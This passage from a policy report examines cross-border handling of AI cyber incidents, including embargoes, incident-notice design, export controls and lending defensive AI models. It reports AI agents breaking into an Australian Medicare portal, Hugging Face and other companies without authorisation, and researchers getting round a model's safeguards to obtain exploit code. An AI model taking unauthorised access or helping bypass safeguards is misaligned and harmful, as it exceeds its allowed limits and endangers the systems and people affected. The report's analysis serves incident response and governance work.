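A provider can sometimes release a fix without revealing the cause. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that turns website names into network addresses. The companies involved wrote patches that did not immediately reveal the problem, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public. Moussouris, who helped coordinate the effort, recalls that a security company accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches shipped.

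Thirteen days would be a long head start today. Volker Dusch, who worked on the PHP repair, told Barnes that anyone can now turn a patch into an attack much faster than before, even when the program's source code is hidden. Sending the fix first still helps those who install it quickly, but it exposes the many who don't. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch, and at least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions too old for the project to support.

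AI safeguards may be easier to repair without revealing the flaw. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can change the safeguard for every customer at once, and outsiders have no patch to take apart. It can then tell other developers what went wrong, in case their models have the same fault. This does not work for a model whose weights are already public, because copies will keep running without the new safeguard. A detailed report would mostly help people who want to abuse those copies. In that case, it is more useful to warn those who can block the harm elsewhere, such as a company that sells dangerous chemicals.

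### Logs and suspension

Logging who opened a file, and when, makes a leak easier to trace and may discourage one. Providers can also give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that a leaked page points to its source. Neither method helps when someone finds the same flaw independently, as Calif, OpenAI and Chainguard each say they did with PHP. An attacker could have done the same, so when Amazon recorded attempts on 17 October, even a perfect log of the embargoed files could not have proved whether someone had leaked them. Those running an arrangement should therefore be slow to accuse a member because of timing alone.

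Suspension is the main penalty available to a voluntary arrangement, and Microsoft has used it. The company gives selected security firms early details of flaws in its products. In 2012, after attack code leaked, it expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese firewall maker, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. In 2025, after hackers exploited its SharePoint software and some experts suspected another leak, it stopped sending sample attack code early to some Chinese companies but continued to send them written descriptions.

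The later response seems the better model for governments. Expelling a country would leave its hospitals without warnings because of something its intelligence service did. Members could instead give the country less detail, then restore full access after a fixed period if there is no further breach. But restricting access cannot recall what has already leaked, and it does not deter a government that values one good secret more than years of membership.

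### False reports and requests made in order to spy

The PHP security team has published 15 flaws since 1 July and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a team member must read each one and try to reproduce the problem before deciding, according to Daubois (2026) in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*. This rule is sound in ordinary weeks, but during an emergency it could create a backlog, which an attacker could lengthen by submitting hundreds of plausible fake reports.

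False claims also spread in public. Dusch checked several attack demonstrations posted on social media and found they worked only against specially altered software. Established companies made mistakes too. Sophos withdrew a report of a successful attack, and Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, retracted a statement linking the flaws to a breach at a European government agency.

Chainguard broke the embargo partly because of reports that attacks had succeeded, and those reports appear to have been wrong. In an AI arrangement, a hostile government could plant a similar report to make members publish details before their repairs were ready. Members could guard against this by asking for evidence like Karimi's, which tied each incoming request to what the server then did. They could still circulate a report without such evidence as a warning marked unconfirmed, but it would not end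 an embargo.

A request for help can be an attempt to spy. The Charter is fairly safe from this because outsiders can see whether a town is under water, and they would quickly catch a government that invented a flood to get pictures of a neighbour's border. Outsiders can't see an intrusion, so a government could report one to learn which flaws a provider knows about. It could also submit its own malicious code and ask whether anyone has seen it before, to find out whether its spies had been discovered.

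Checking the caller's identity does not help here, because the caller may be a genuine official. The operator can ask for logs from the affected system and answer only about their contents, which prevents the caller from searching for unrelated secrets. If a government asks for a search of a power grid, the operator can require proof that the grid's owner has agreed. For the planted sample, the safest reply is to explain how to remove the code without saying who else has reported it. This withholds information that might help an honest victim find the intruder, but the operator can pass a message to the other victims and let them decide whether to make contact. The provider reveals least if it keeps the model on its own computers and shares only the findings.

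## Getting incident warnings across borders

Confidentiality rules matter only after somebody has sent a warning, and in 2026 AI companies sent some important warnings late. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website in June, and OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia what it had found. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

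### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach began during internal training and testing, when OpenAI asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure, so it got into a non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of the benefits agency Services Australia. OpenAI said it had not authorised this and had found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

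A minister later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Most of the dates below come from the account of these documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting, is the source for the contacts with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and with OpenAI on 22 September.

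| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The model gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | After the weekend, they start testing whether the weakness is real |
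| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency tells the Signals Directorate |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator have heard |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

The prime minister's office thus learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and the Australian government took the remaining nine to inform the office. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review billions of earlier runs.

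OpenAI says it waited 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and then hand over a detailed account. It has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Despite the wait, the first notice was unreliable. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Eighteen days later, in a public statement, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

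The email described a "security vulnerability", and Australian staff handled it much like any other tip about a bug. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also faults the government's procedures, which suit malicious hacking and did not help officials recognise something new. As a result, nobody looked early at what the incident meant for policy.

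High-level contact did not make up for the missing channel. According to Bot Mutiny, the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) gives a chronology based on a talk by OpenAI at a security conference. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the announcement to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI traced an intrusion into its own systems and began cancelling stolen credentials. Some belonged to Hugging Face, so OpenAI asked it on 20 July for help cancelling them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were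 investigating the same agents. It said so publicly the next day, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) relays a report that counts from the weekend of 11 July, when the attack took place. The count is about right, but it makes OpenAI sound as if it was withholding what it knew. If OpenAI's talk was accurate, the company worked out its own role during the conversation in which it was supposed to be informing Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had good reason to give an account that made it look slow rather than secretive.

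A reporting deadline would have helped little here, because it starts to run only once a company knows it has something to report. Hugging Face had seen the attack and OpenAI held the logs that identified the attacker, so the two needed to share what they had. An AI operator could have sent a description of the attack to every major developer on 16 July and asked each to check whether the agents were its own, much as WHO asks governments to verify unofficial reports of outbreaks. OpenAI might at first have answered "no" in good faith, so developers would need to be able to correct their replies.

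OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it's unclear whether the AI Act required a report.

The attack fell outside California's SB 53 because it caused no known harm of the kind the law requires, and the clause on deceptive models did not clearly apply (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls the gap a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition of an incident from January, and Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met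 it.

Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will have effects around the world. But a stricter threshold would solve only part of the problem of warning other countries. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to California in August, the law would not have required the state to tell the Australian government.

### What a nuclear accident notice contains

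A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and Swedish officials began asking their neighbours where the fallout was coming from. Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening in a few sentences on the news, almost three days after the explosion.

That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident alongside the assistance treaty. The duty to notify arises when radioactive material has escaped, or probably will, and could affect safety in another country. The state responsible must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It can do this directly or through the IAEA. Article 5 lists what the state must send as the information becomes available:

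- the time, place and nature of the accident
- the facility or activity involved
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident may develop
- the make-up, quantity and height of the release, as far as practicable
- current and forecast weather and water conditions
- results of radiation monitoring
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site
- how the release will probably behave over time

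The word "assumed" is worth copying because it lets a government send its best guess about the cause and correct it later, in the updates the treaty requires until the emergency ends. OpenAI did roughly the opposite when it held back its findings until it had a full account. Article 7 also requires each country to name a contact point that is available around the clock.

Under the treaty, the country that had the accident decides whether to notify others, a weakness that an AI version would share. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. French and German specialists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant was the source, and no country has admitted responsibility. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to endanger health, so a government could argue that the treaty did not apply.

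Chernobyl and the ruthenium release came to light because instruments in other countries detected the radiation. An AI agent that enters a foreign network may leave few signs, and Services Australia seems not to have known for twelve weeks that one had entered its network. An arrangement for AI incident warnings will therefore depend much more on the sender's honesty than a nuclear one does.

### Contact points that answer at night

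OpenAI's email waited almost 36 hours before anybody read it, far longer than any request to the Charter's on-call officers in 2024.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty with about 80 parties, has a network for urgent help with cybercrime investigations. Article 35 requires each party to name a contact point that operates 24 hours a day, seven days a week, with trained and equipped staff. The contact points give technical advice, help to collect evidence and locate suspects, and arrange for companies to preserve data that they might otherwise delete. A preservation order lasts at least 60 days, which gives the requesting country time to make a formal request for the data. Under Article 26, a government may also volunteer information from its own investigations and attach conditions such as confidentiality.

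Preserving data would be useful in AI incidents, because a developer's logs may be the only record of what an agent did. Australia and the United States both belong to the network, so they already had a staffed line between them in August.

The network would have been an awkward fit, however, because it exists for criminal investigations and the treaty defines illegal access as an intentional act. Fischer and Presta point out a similar difficulty with the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires proof that somebody intentionally entered a computer without authority. A duty officer might reasonably have replied that an agent pursuing a question about skin medicines was not a police matter. OpenAI also could not have used the network itself and would have needed American officials to pass on the message. China and Russia are not parties to the treaty.

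An AI arrangement should therefore copy the staffing and the preservation rule but let contact points act before anyone has established that a crime occurred. Many countries could use their cyber response teams as contact points, since these teams already work nights.

### Channels built for AI

The leading developers have a private channel for sharing warnings. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats from people misusing them, and capabilities that might cause severe harm. Their engineers can understand one another's technical warnings without much explanation, and they don't have to wait for a ministry to forward them. But only developers can join the channel. Hugging Face was not a member when the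 Forum announced the agreement, and a victim such as Services Australia would not be eligible.

The US and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September 2026. It could be valuable if, say, a Chinese company's agent strayed into an American power company's network and Washington mistook it for an attack. For the channel to work in such a case, each side needs to know which incidents to report, which office will answer, and how soon. Earlier attempts at contact between the two militaries have failed because one side did not answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

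The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow opened in 1988, are a better model than a hotline reserved for crises. Their staff exchange notices in set formats, for example before missile tests, so they use the link regularly and would soon notice if it stopped working. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use it for serious computer incidents too. American and Chinese officials could likewise begin with routine messages, such as monthly tests of the link and notices of AI incidents that are already public.

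A two-country channel would not have helped Australia. Singapore's October 2026 proposal for a voluntary reporting pilot comes closer to meeting that need. A pilot is an easy way to find out whether people in different countries can fill in the same form, but it would not settle whether companies report promptly. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was apparently voluntary too.

Australia now intends to make incident reporting compulsory. Its planned AI regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government hopes to legislate in 2027 but has not defined "rapidly". It has accepted all 18 of its review's recommendations, including one to consider compulsory reports with a deadline. EconoTimes' *Australia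 Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations contain no reporting rule or start date.

### A minimal warning message

The nuclear list is a good starting point for an AI warning. The version below leaves out the weather information, adds a request for a reply, and should take less than an hour to complete. The right-hand column shows what OpenAI could plausibly have written on 13 August, judging by what it disclosed later.

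| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Sender | OpenAI's security team, with the phone number of an engineer on duty |
| Message number | 1 (later messages correct this one) |
| Who is affected | Services Australia, Medicare statistics website; possibly other Australian bodies |
| Time | 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. in Canberra; found by 12 August |
| What happened | A model in training gained non-public access to the website |
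| Role of AI | The model acted without authorisation; confidence high |
| Current danger | No sign of continuing access, but the weakness may still be open |
| What to do now | Restrict the website and keep all logs since June |
| Not yet known | Whether the model took credentials or personal data |
| Handling | Who may see this message, and when the sender plans to publish |
| Reply | Please confirm by phone within an hour; next message within 24 hours |

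The entry for the role of AI would have helped Services Australia's staff most. The email did mention an OpenAI model, but a separate field could have prompted them to call the AI Safety Institute as well as their own testers. With the field for unknowns, OpenAI could have avoided making its statement about credentials. The form also includes a question about publication because the Australian government worried that the company would announce the breach before the government was ready.

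The form does not ask how the model got in, because those details could help an attacker and several offices may handle the message before it reaches someone who can use them. The engineer on duty can share the details with that person over a secure connection. The sender also doesn't need to describe the model's design, which a company would be reluctant to send abroad and which doesn't help anyone close a hole in a website.

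### What a 24-hour rule would have changed for Australia

Suppose OpenAI had been required to send this message within 24 hours of discovery, and Australia had been required to staff a contact point and pass the warning to its senior officials within another day.

| Step | What happened | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the breach | By 12 August | By 12 August |
| Services Australia reads the warning | 11 September | 13 August |
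| The prime minister's office hears | About 19 September | 14 August |

The prime minister's office would have heard roughly 36 days sooner, but still eight weeks after the breach. Shortening that eight-week delay depends on monitoring agents while they run. OpenAI says it has since expanded its monitoring and tightened network restrictions.

An earlier warning would probably have made little practical difference this time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor, and there is no public evidence that anyone else used the same weakness. But OpenAI could not be sure of that in August, and Australia didn't know there was anything to check. If the model had taken a password that opened other government systems, an extra month without warning would have given a thief plenty of time to use it.

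The deadline depends on what counts as discovery. OpenAI could have argued that it had not discovered the incident until it finished investigating, which would have made the deadline meaningless. The deadline should run from when the company has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model entered someone else's system, as it does under the EU's Code of Practice.

Companies may object, with some reason, that such a rule would send governments too many trivial notices. OpenAI's review identified activity involving four Australian bodies, and the cases varied widely. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, OpenAI's agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public, and their attempts to get past access controls failed. At the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a public mapping tool returned technical information as well as crime figures. A 24-hour rule could cover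 only successful unauthorised access, with failed attempts going into a weekly list. The Institute would presumably still want to know that a model had tried to get past its access controls.

### When only the company knows

The nuclear treaty makes governments responsible for reporting accidents, and a government can usually find out what has happened at a reactor on its territory. But an AI developer's government may not know that anything has gone wrong. PM&C accepts that developers have the clearest view of their models' behaviour, and recommends working more closely with them and considering compulsory reporting.

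The company should therefore send the first message directly to the affected country's contact point, with a copy to its own government. Sending it through the home government would let officials check the facts and add what they know, but they might hold it back for diplomatic reasons. A direct message carries more legal risk for an American company, since the 2015 information-sharing act does not cover warnings to foreign governments. Congress could fix that with a narrow amendment covering warnings to registered contact points.

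Sometimes more than one organization could be expected to send the warning. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public almost two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. A rule could make both the tester and the developer responsible for sending a warning until one of them has done so. This might produce duplicate warnings, but that is better than each organization assuming the other has sent one.

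### Secret sources and suspicious recipients

An intelligence service may learn of an AI attack before any company does, for instance by intercepting the attackers' messages. It will hesitate to send a warning that would reveal how it found out. American intelligence agencies have a rule for a similar dilemma. They must warn people who face a credible threat of murder, serious injury or kidnapping, but they can waive this duty if a warning would unduly endanger their sources or methods.

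The warning form has no field for the source, so an intelligence service can say which systems to protect without revealing how it knows. But the recipient then has less reason to believe the warning. In March 2024 the United States warned publicly that extremists planned to attack concerts in Moscow, and American officials say they also warned the Russian government privately. President Putin dismissed Western warnings as blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city.

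A rival is more likely to act on a warning it can check. If the warning gives an exact time and names a system, the recipient can look in its own logs. Services Australia confirmed its weakness about a day after its staff began testing. A company can usually give those details safely, because everyone assumes it keeps records of its own models. An intelligence service often can't, because a precise time may reveal which message it intercepted. If both know of an incident, the company should send the warning.

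A rival might also use a warning about a weak safeguard to bypass it, or treat a report of an accident as a confession to an attack. Leaving the bypass method out of the warning removes most of the first risk. To address the second, members could agree beforehand that a notice is not an admission of responsibility, as the EU's Code already provides for companies.

The opposite deception, in which a government blames a company's AI agent for its own hacking, is harder to deal with. If its hackers were caught inside a foreign ministry's systems, the government could send a notice saying that the agent had gained access by mistake. Recipients should act on the protective advice at once, but they needn't accept the explanation until the company has let independent investigators compare its logs with the ministry's. There is a precedent for this request, since OpenAI allowed an outside investigation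 of the Hugging Face breach.

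## Lending defensive AI capability to other countries

A country that receives a clear warning may still be unable to act on it. Its engineers have to find the weakness in their own systems, write a fix and test it. Advanced AI models can speed up much of this work, but the strongest models belong to a few companies, whose governments can forbid them to share those models abroad. The US government did this in June 2026, and for more than two weeks nobody abroad could use Anthropic's two newest models.

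### Four forms of help

The table lists the main ways to help, from the least risky to the most.

| Form of help | What the borrower gets | Can the provider end it? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished fixes and detection rules | A patch, or a pattern that security software can search for | No | Attackers study the patch |
| Experts run the model for the victim | Findings and advice | Yes | The experts learn the victim's weak points |
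| Hosted access | Use of a model on the provider's computers | Yes, within minutes | The borrower asks for help with an attack |
| Model weights | A copy of the model | No | The borrower can remove the safeguards, or lose the copy to a thief |

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) ranks the risks in much the same way. It rates direct access as the most dangerous because a user can try to steer the model towards an attack. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has far less that they could use in an attack.

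The Charter's members share satellite images but keep control of the satellites. A user names the area, and the space agency decides how to point the camera. AI help could largely follow this pattern. Since August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to submit their own code to Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking skills, and receive a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. They can't prompt the model directly, and a person has to approve every patch.

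Unlike a satellite, which can photograph a town without its cooperation, a model has to read the victim's code or logs. Many governments would hesitate to send the software that runs their power grid to a company in California. Fighting an intruder still inside a network also takes a long exchange of questions and answers, which a tool that only returns patches doesn't allow. The provider's experts could run that exchange with the victim's team on the phone, but an attack on twenty countries would soon occupy them all and make hosted access hard to avoid.

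Emergency loans of defensive AI should not include model weights. The only good reason to lend weights is that the victim's network can't connect to the outside, and in that case the victim can use a model whose weights are already public.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations could use the model to search software for flaws. They had hosted access through Anthropic or a cloud company. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

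The first partners were mostly American companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations based in more than 15 countries, many of them in the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. BT, the telecoms company, was the first British firm to join publicly, according to Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026).

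According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new participant had to meet security requirements, and for most of them the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration access to a preventive programme, but it would exclude nearly every water company and hospital in a small country, even those that urgently needed help.

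In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to any security team that applies and qualifies, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. This is close to the tiered access an international arrangement would need, except that a company sets the tiers.

### The export-control order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to end all access to both by foreign nationals.

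Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Kahn (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this an escalation and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

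The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. The administration feared that hostile users could do the same, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) names military intelligence users in China and Russia as a particular concern. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that officials wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable to return "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026).

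Anthropic considered the discovery minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including several much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after Anthropic improved them. The order was also broader than the problem. Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and went only to defenders Anthropic had chosen.

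On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, while Fable 5 stayed off (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. It is less clear when foreign Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 back. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing "the broader set of domestic and international partners" with the government, and a brief update on 1 July reported that access to both models was restored but did not mention those partners.

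### What foreign defenders lost

Foreign defenders probably lost less than the uproar suggested. Mythos 5 had been available for only three days. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, including, on a literal reading, Mythos Preview. Losing Fable 5 mattered little for security work, because it passed blocked security questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, which remained available. The security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

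For foreign partners, the way the models were withdrawn and restored was worse than the loss itself. They were given no notice, no reasons and no return date, and American organizations got Mythos 5 back first. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that security leaders called for an end to the controls because the restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage. *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reports that somebody had sued the government over the restriction by 24 June.

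*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the order also affected American defenders, including parts of the National Security Agency. According to GovConWire, an official said the agency had been testing its own networks with Mythos, through Glasswing. Since the government interrupted its own security tests by accident, it is unlikely to have thought much about how the order would affect foreign defenders, such as a hospital in Lisbon.

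An emergency arrangement could remove one cause of the damage fairly easily. Anthropic cut off all its users because it didn't know who they were. If each borrower registers named and verified people in advance, a government can exclude some of them without cutting off the rest.

### China's draft rules

China may soon restrict lending as well. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use a model through a website, app or programming interface. It also exempts technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's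 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The Chinese draft would restrict copies but not hosted access, which the American order stopped. China's approach suits emergency lending better, since the provider can end hosted access. But it may not help much in practice, because a government that distrusts Chinese companies won't send them its code during an attack.

### Clearing the way in advance

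Disaster relief workers ran into the same kind of barrier. Foreign teams would arrive after an earthquake with radios and satellite phones, then wait for customs officers and telecoms regulators to let them use the equipment. Governments adopted the Tampere Convention in 1998 to deal with this, and it took effect in January 2005. About fifty states are parties.

Article 9 asks them to reduce the rules that hold up emergency equipment, including import and export restrictions. It suggests several methods:

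- clearing equipment for emergency use before a disaster
- recognizing another country's approval or operating licence
- exempting equipment from certain rules while relief work lasts
- speeding up reviews, or waiving rules temporarily

The country in trouble decides whether to accept an offer. As far as its law allows, it protects the helpers from arrest over their relief work, doesn't tax or seize their equipment, and lets them take it home. Either side can end the help at any time by written notice.

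An AI version could use nearly all of this. The US government could license hosted access in advance for named response teams abroad, and Japan could accept a security check that Britain had already done. But Article 9 applies only "when possible" and within national law, and on 12 June American officials would surely have said that it wasn't possible. Nobody seems to publish how often countries have used the treaty, so it's hard to tell how much equipment has cleared customs sooner because of it.

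In 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls, agreed on a firmer exemption. Its limits on technology for hacking software would not apply to people who disclose flaws or respond to cyber incidents. The United States later added the exemption to its own rules. It lets engineers in different countries discuss an attack without waiting for a licence. It wouldn't have overridden a direct order like the one Anthropic received, but it shows that governments can agree on an emergency exception to controls on dangerous software.

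The EU Cybersecurity Reserve provides skilled people at short notice. Under the EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, the EU contracts private security companies in advance to help with serious incidents. National cyber authorities and response teams can call on them, as can EU institutions and some associated countries, including Moldova since 2025. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the Reserve with €36 million for three years. It must answer requests within 48 hours, and it ranks competing requests by factors such as the incident's severity, the victim's importance and the risk of spread. The company and the user sign an agreement that covers liability.

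Paying in advance would suit AI companies because it would cover the cost of keeping capacity available. The Reserve also puts unused hours towards preparation, such as testing a hospital's defences, so the money isn't wasted in a quiet year. But the 48-hour limit is far too long for an automated attack. The EU appears to have published little about how the Reserve has performed in real incidents, and nothing like the Charter's yearly figures on speed.

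### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

A borrowed model is of little use if nobody can deal with what it finds. Anthropic has used Mythos Preview and its other models to search open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard, which gave these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Models flag a possible flaw | 37,966 |
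| Outside security firms review it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirm it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers receive a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers respond | 3,635 |
| Maintainers release a patch | 629 |

The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers directly, some of them false alarms.

A lower count of fixes has received more attention than Anthropic's total of 629. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that had been reported to maintainers. By his count, maintainers have fixed about 4 per cent of the reported flaws, compared with about 12 per cent using Anthropic's total. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's conclusion that the project is "overwhelming" maintainers.

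KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are a subset of the 629, which include patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. The larger number is probably the better guide. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compared the same two counts and found 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 fixes in the ledger. Since then the dashboard count has risen by 208 and the ledger count by only 15, which suggests that the ledger's labels are updated late. But the dashboard count may overstate Anthropic's contribution, because it includes any patch that appeared after the report was sent (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), even if the maintainer might have fixed the flaw anyway.

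Neither count includes fixes Glasswing's partners make to their own products. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may partly explain VulnCheck's harsh tone.

Even by Anthropic's figures, maintainers have patched only one in eight reported flaws. The main shortage is of people, who must check that each flaw is real, and models make this harder by exaggerating. Among flaws that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. The maintainers of cURL, a program that transfers data across the internet, had assessed 25 of 34 published Anthropic reports by November and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to VulnCheck's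 *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

Letting the model write the patches is of limited help. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated flaws under varying conditions. Few patches met the standard for success, which was to close every known route of attack and change nothing else. Many closed some routes and left others open. The result doesn't predict how a borrowed model would do today, because stronger models have come out since and the six flaws are a small sample chosen for difficulty. But it is a good reason to have an engineer who knows the system test every fix.

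Checking findings carefully before reporting them may help more than using a better model. KIberblick runs a small flaw-finding service and checks every finding before reporting it. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. These figures come from KIberblick itself, and nobody knows whether the method would scale to 38,000 findings.

An emergency loan should fare better than the ledger suggests, because the borrower is looking for one flaw in one system and badly wants it fixed. But if the flaw is in shared open-source software, the permanent fix may still depend on a volunteer with dozens of unread reports. The arrangement should therefore provide engineers along with the model and pay maintainers for urgent work. Anthropic's new $35 million fund for open-source security gives credits for using Anthropic's models, which don't pay for a volunteer's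 time.

### A hypothetical loan, hour by hour

Suppose attackers are shutting down a water company's pumps in a country with no major AI developer. The country's response team has registered with an international operator, and the US government has already licensed the team's emergency access to hosted AI.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The response team calls the operator and sends logs, the water company's consent and a description of the pump software |
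| 0:20 | The operator verifies the caller and sends any existing warnings and fixes |
| 1:00 | An American provider accepts the request and notifies the Commerce Department, which has two hours to object in writing |
| 3:00 | With no objection, the provider opens access for four named analysts, for 72 hours, to examine the pump software only |
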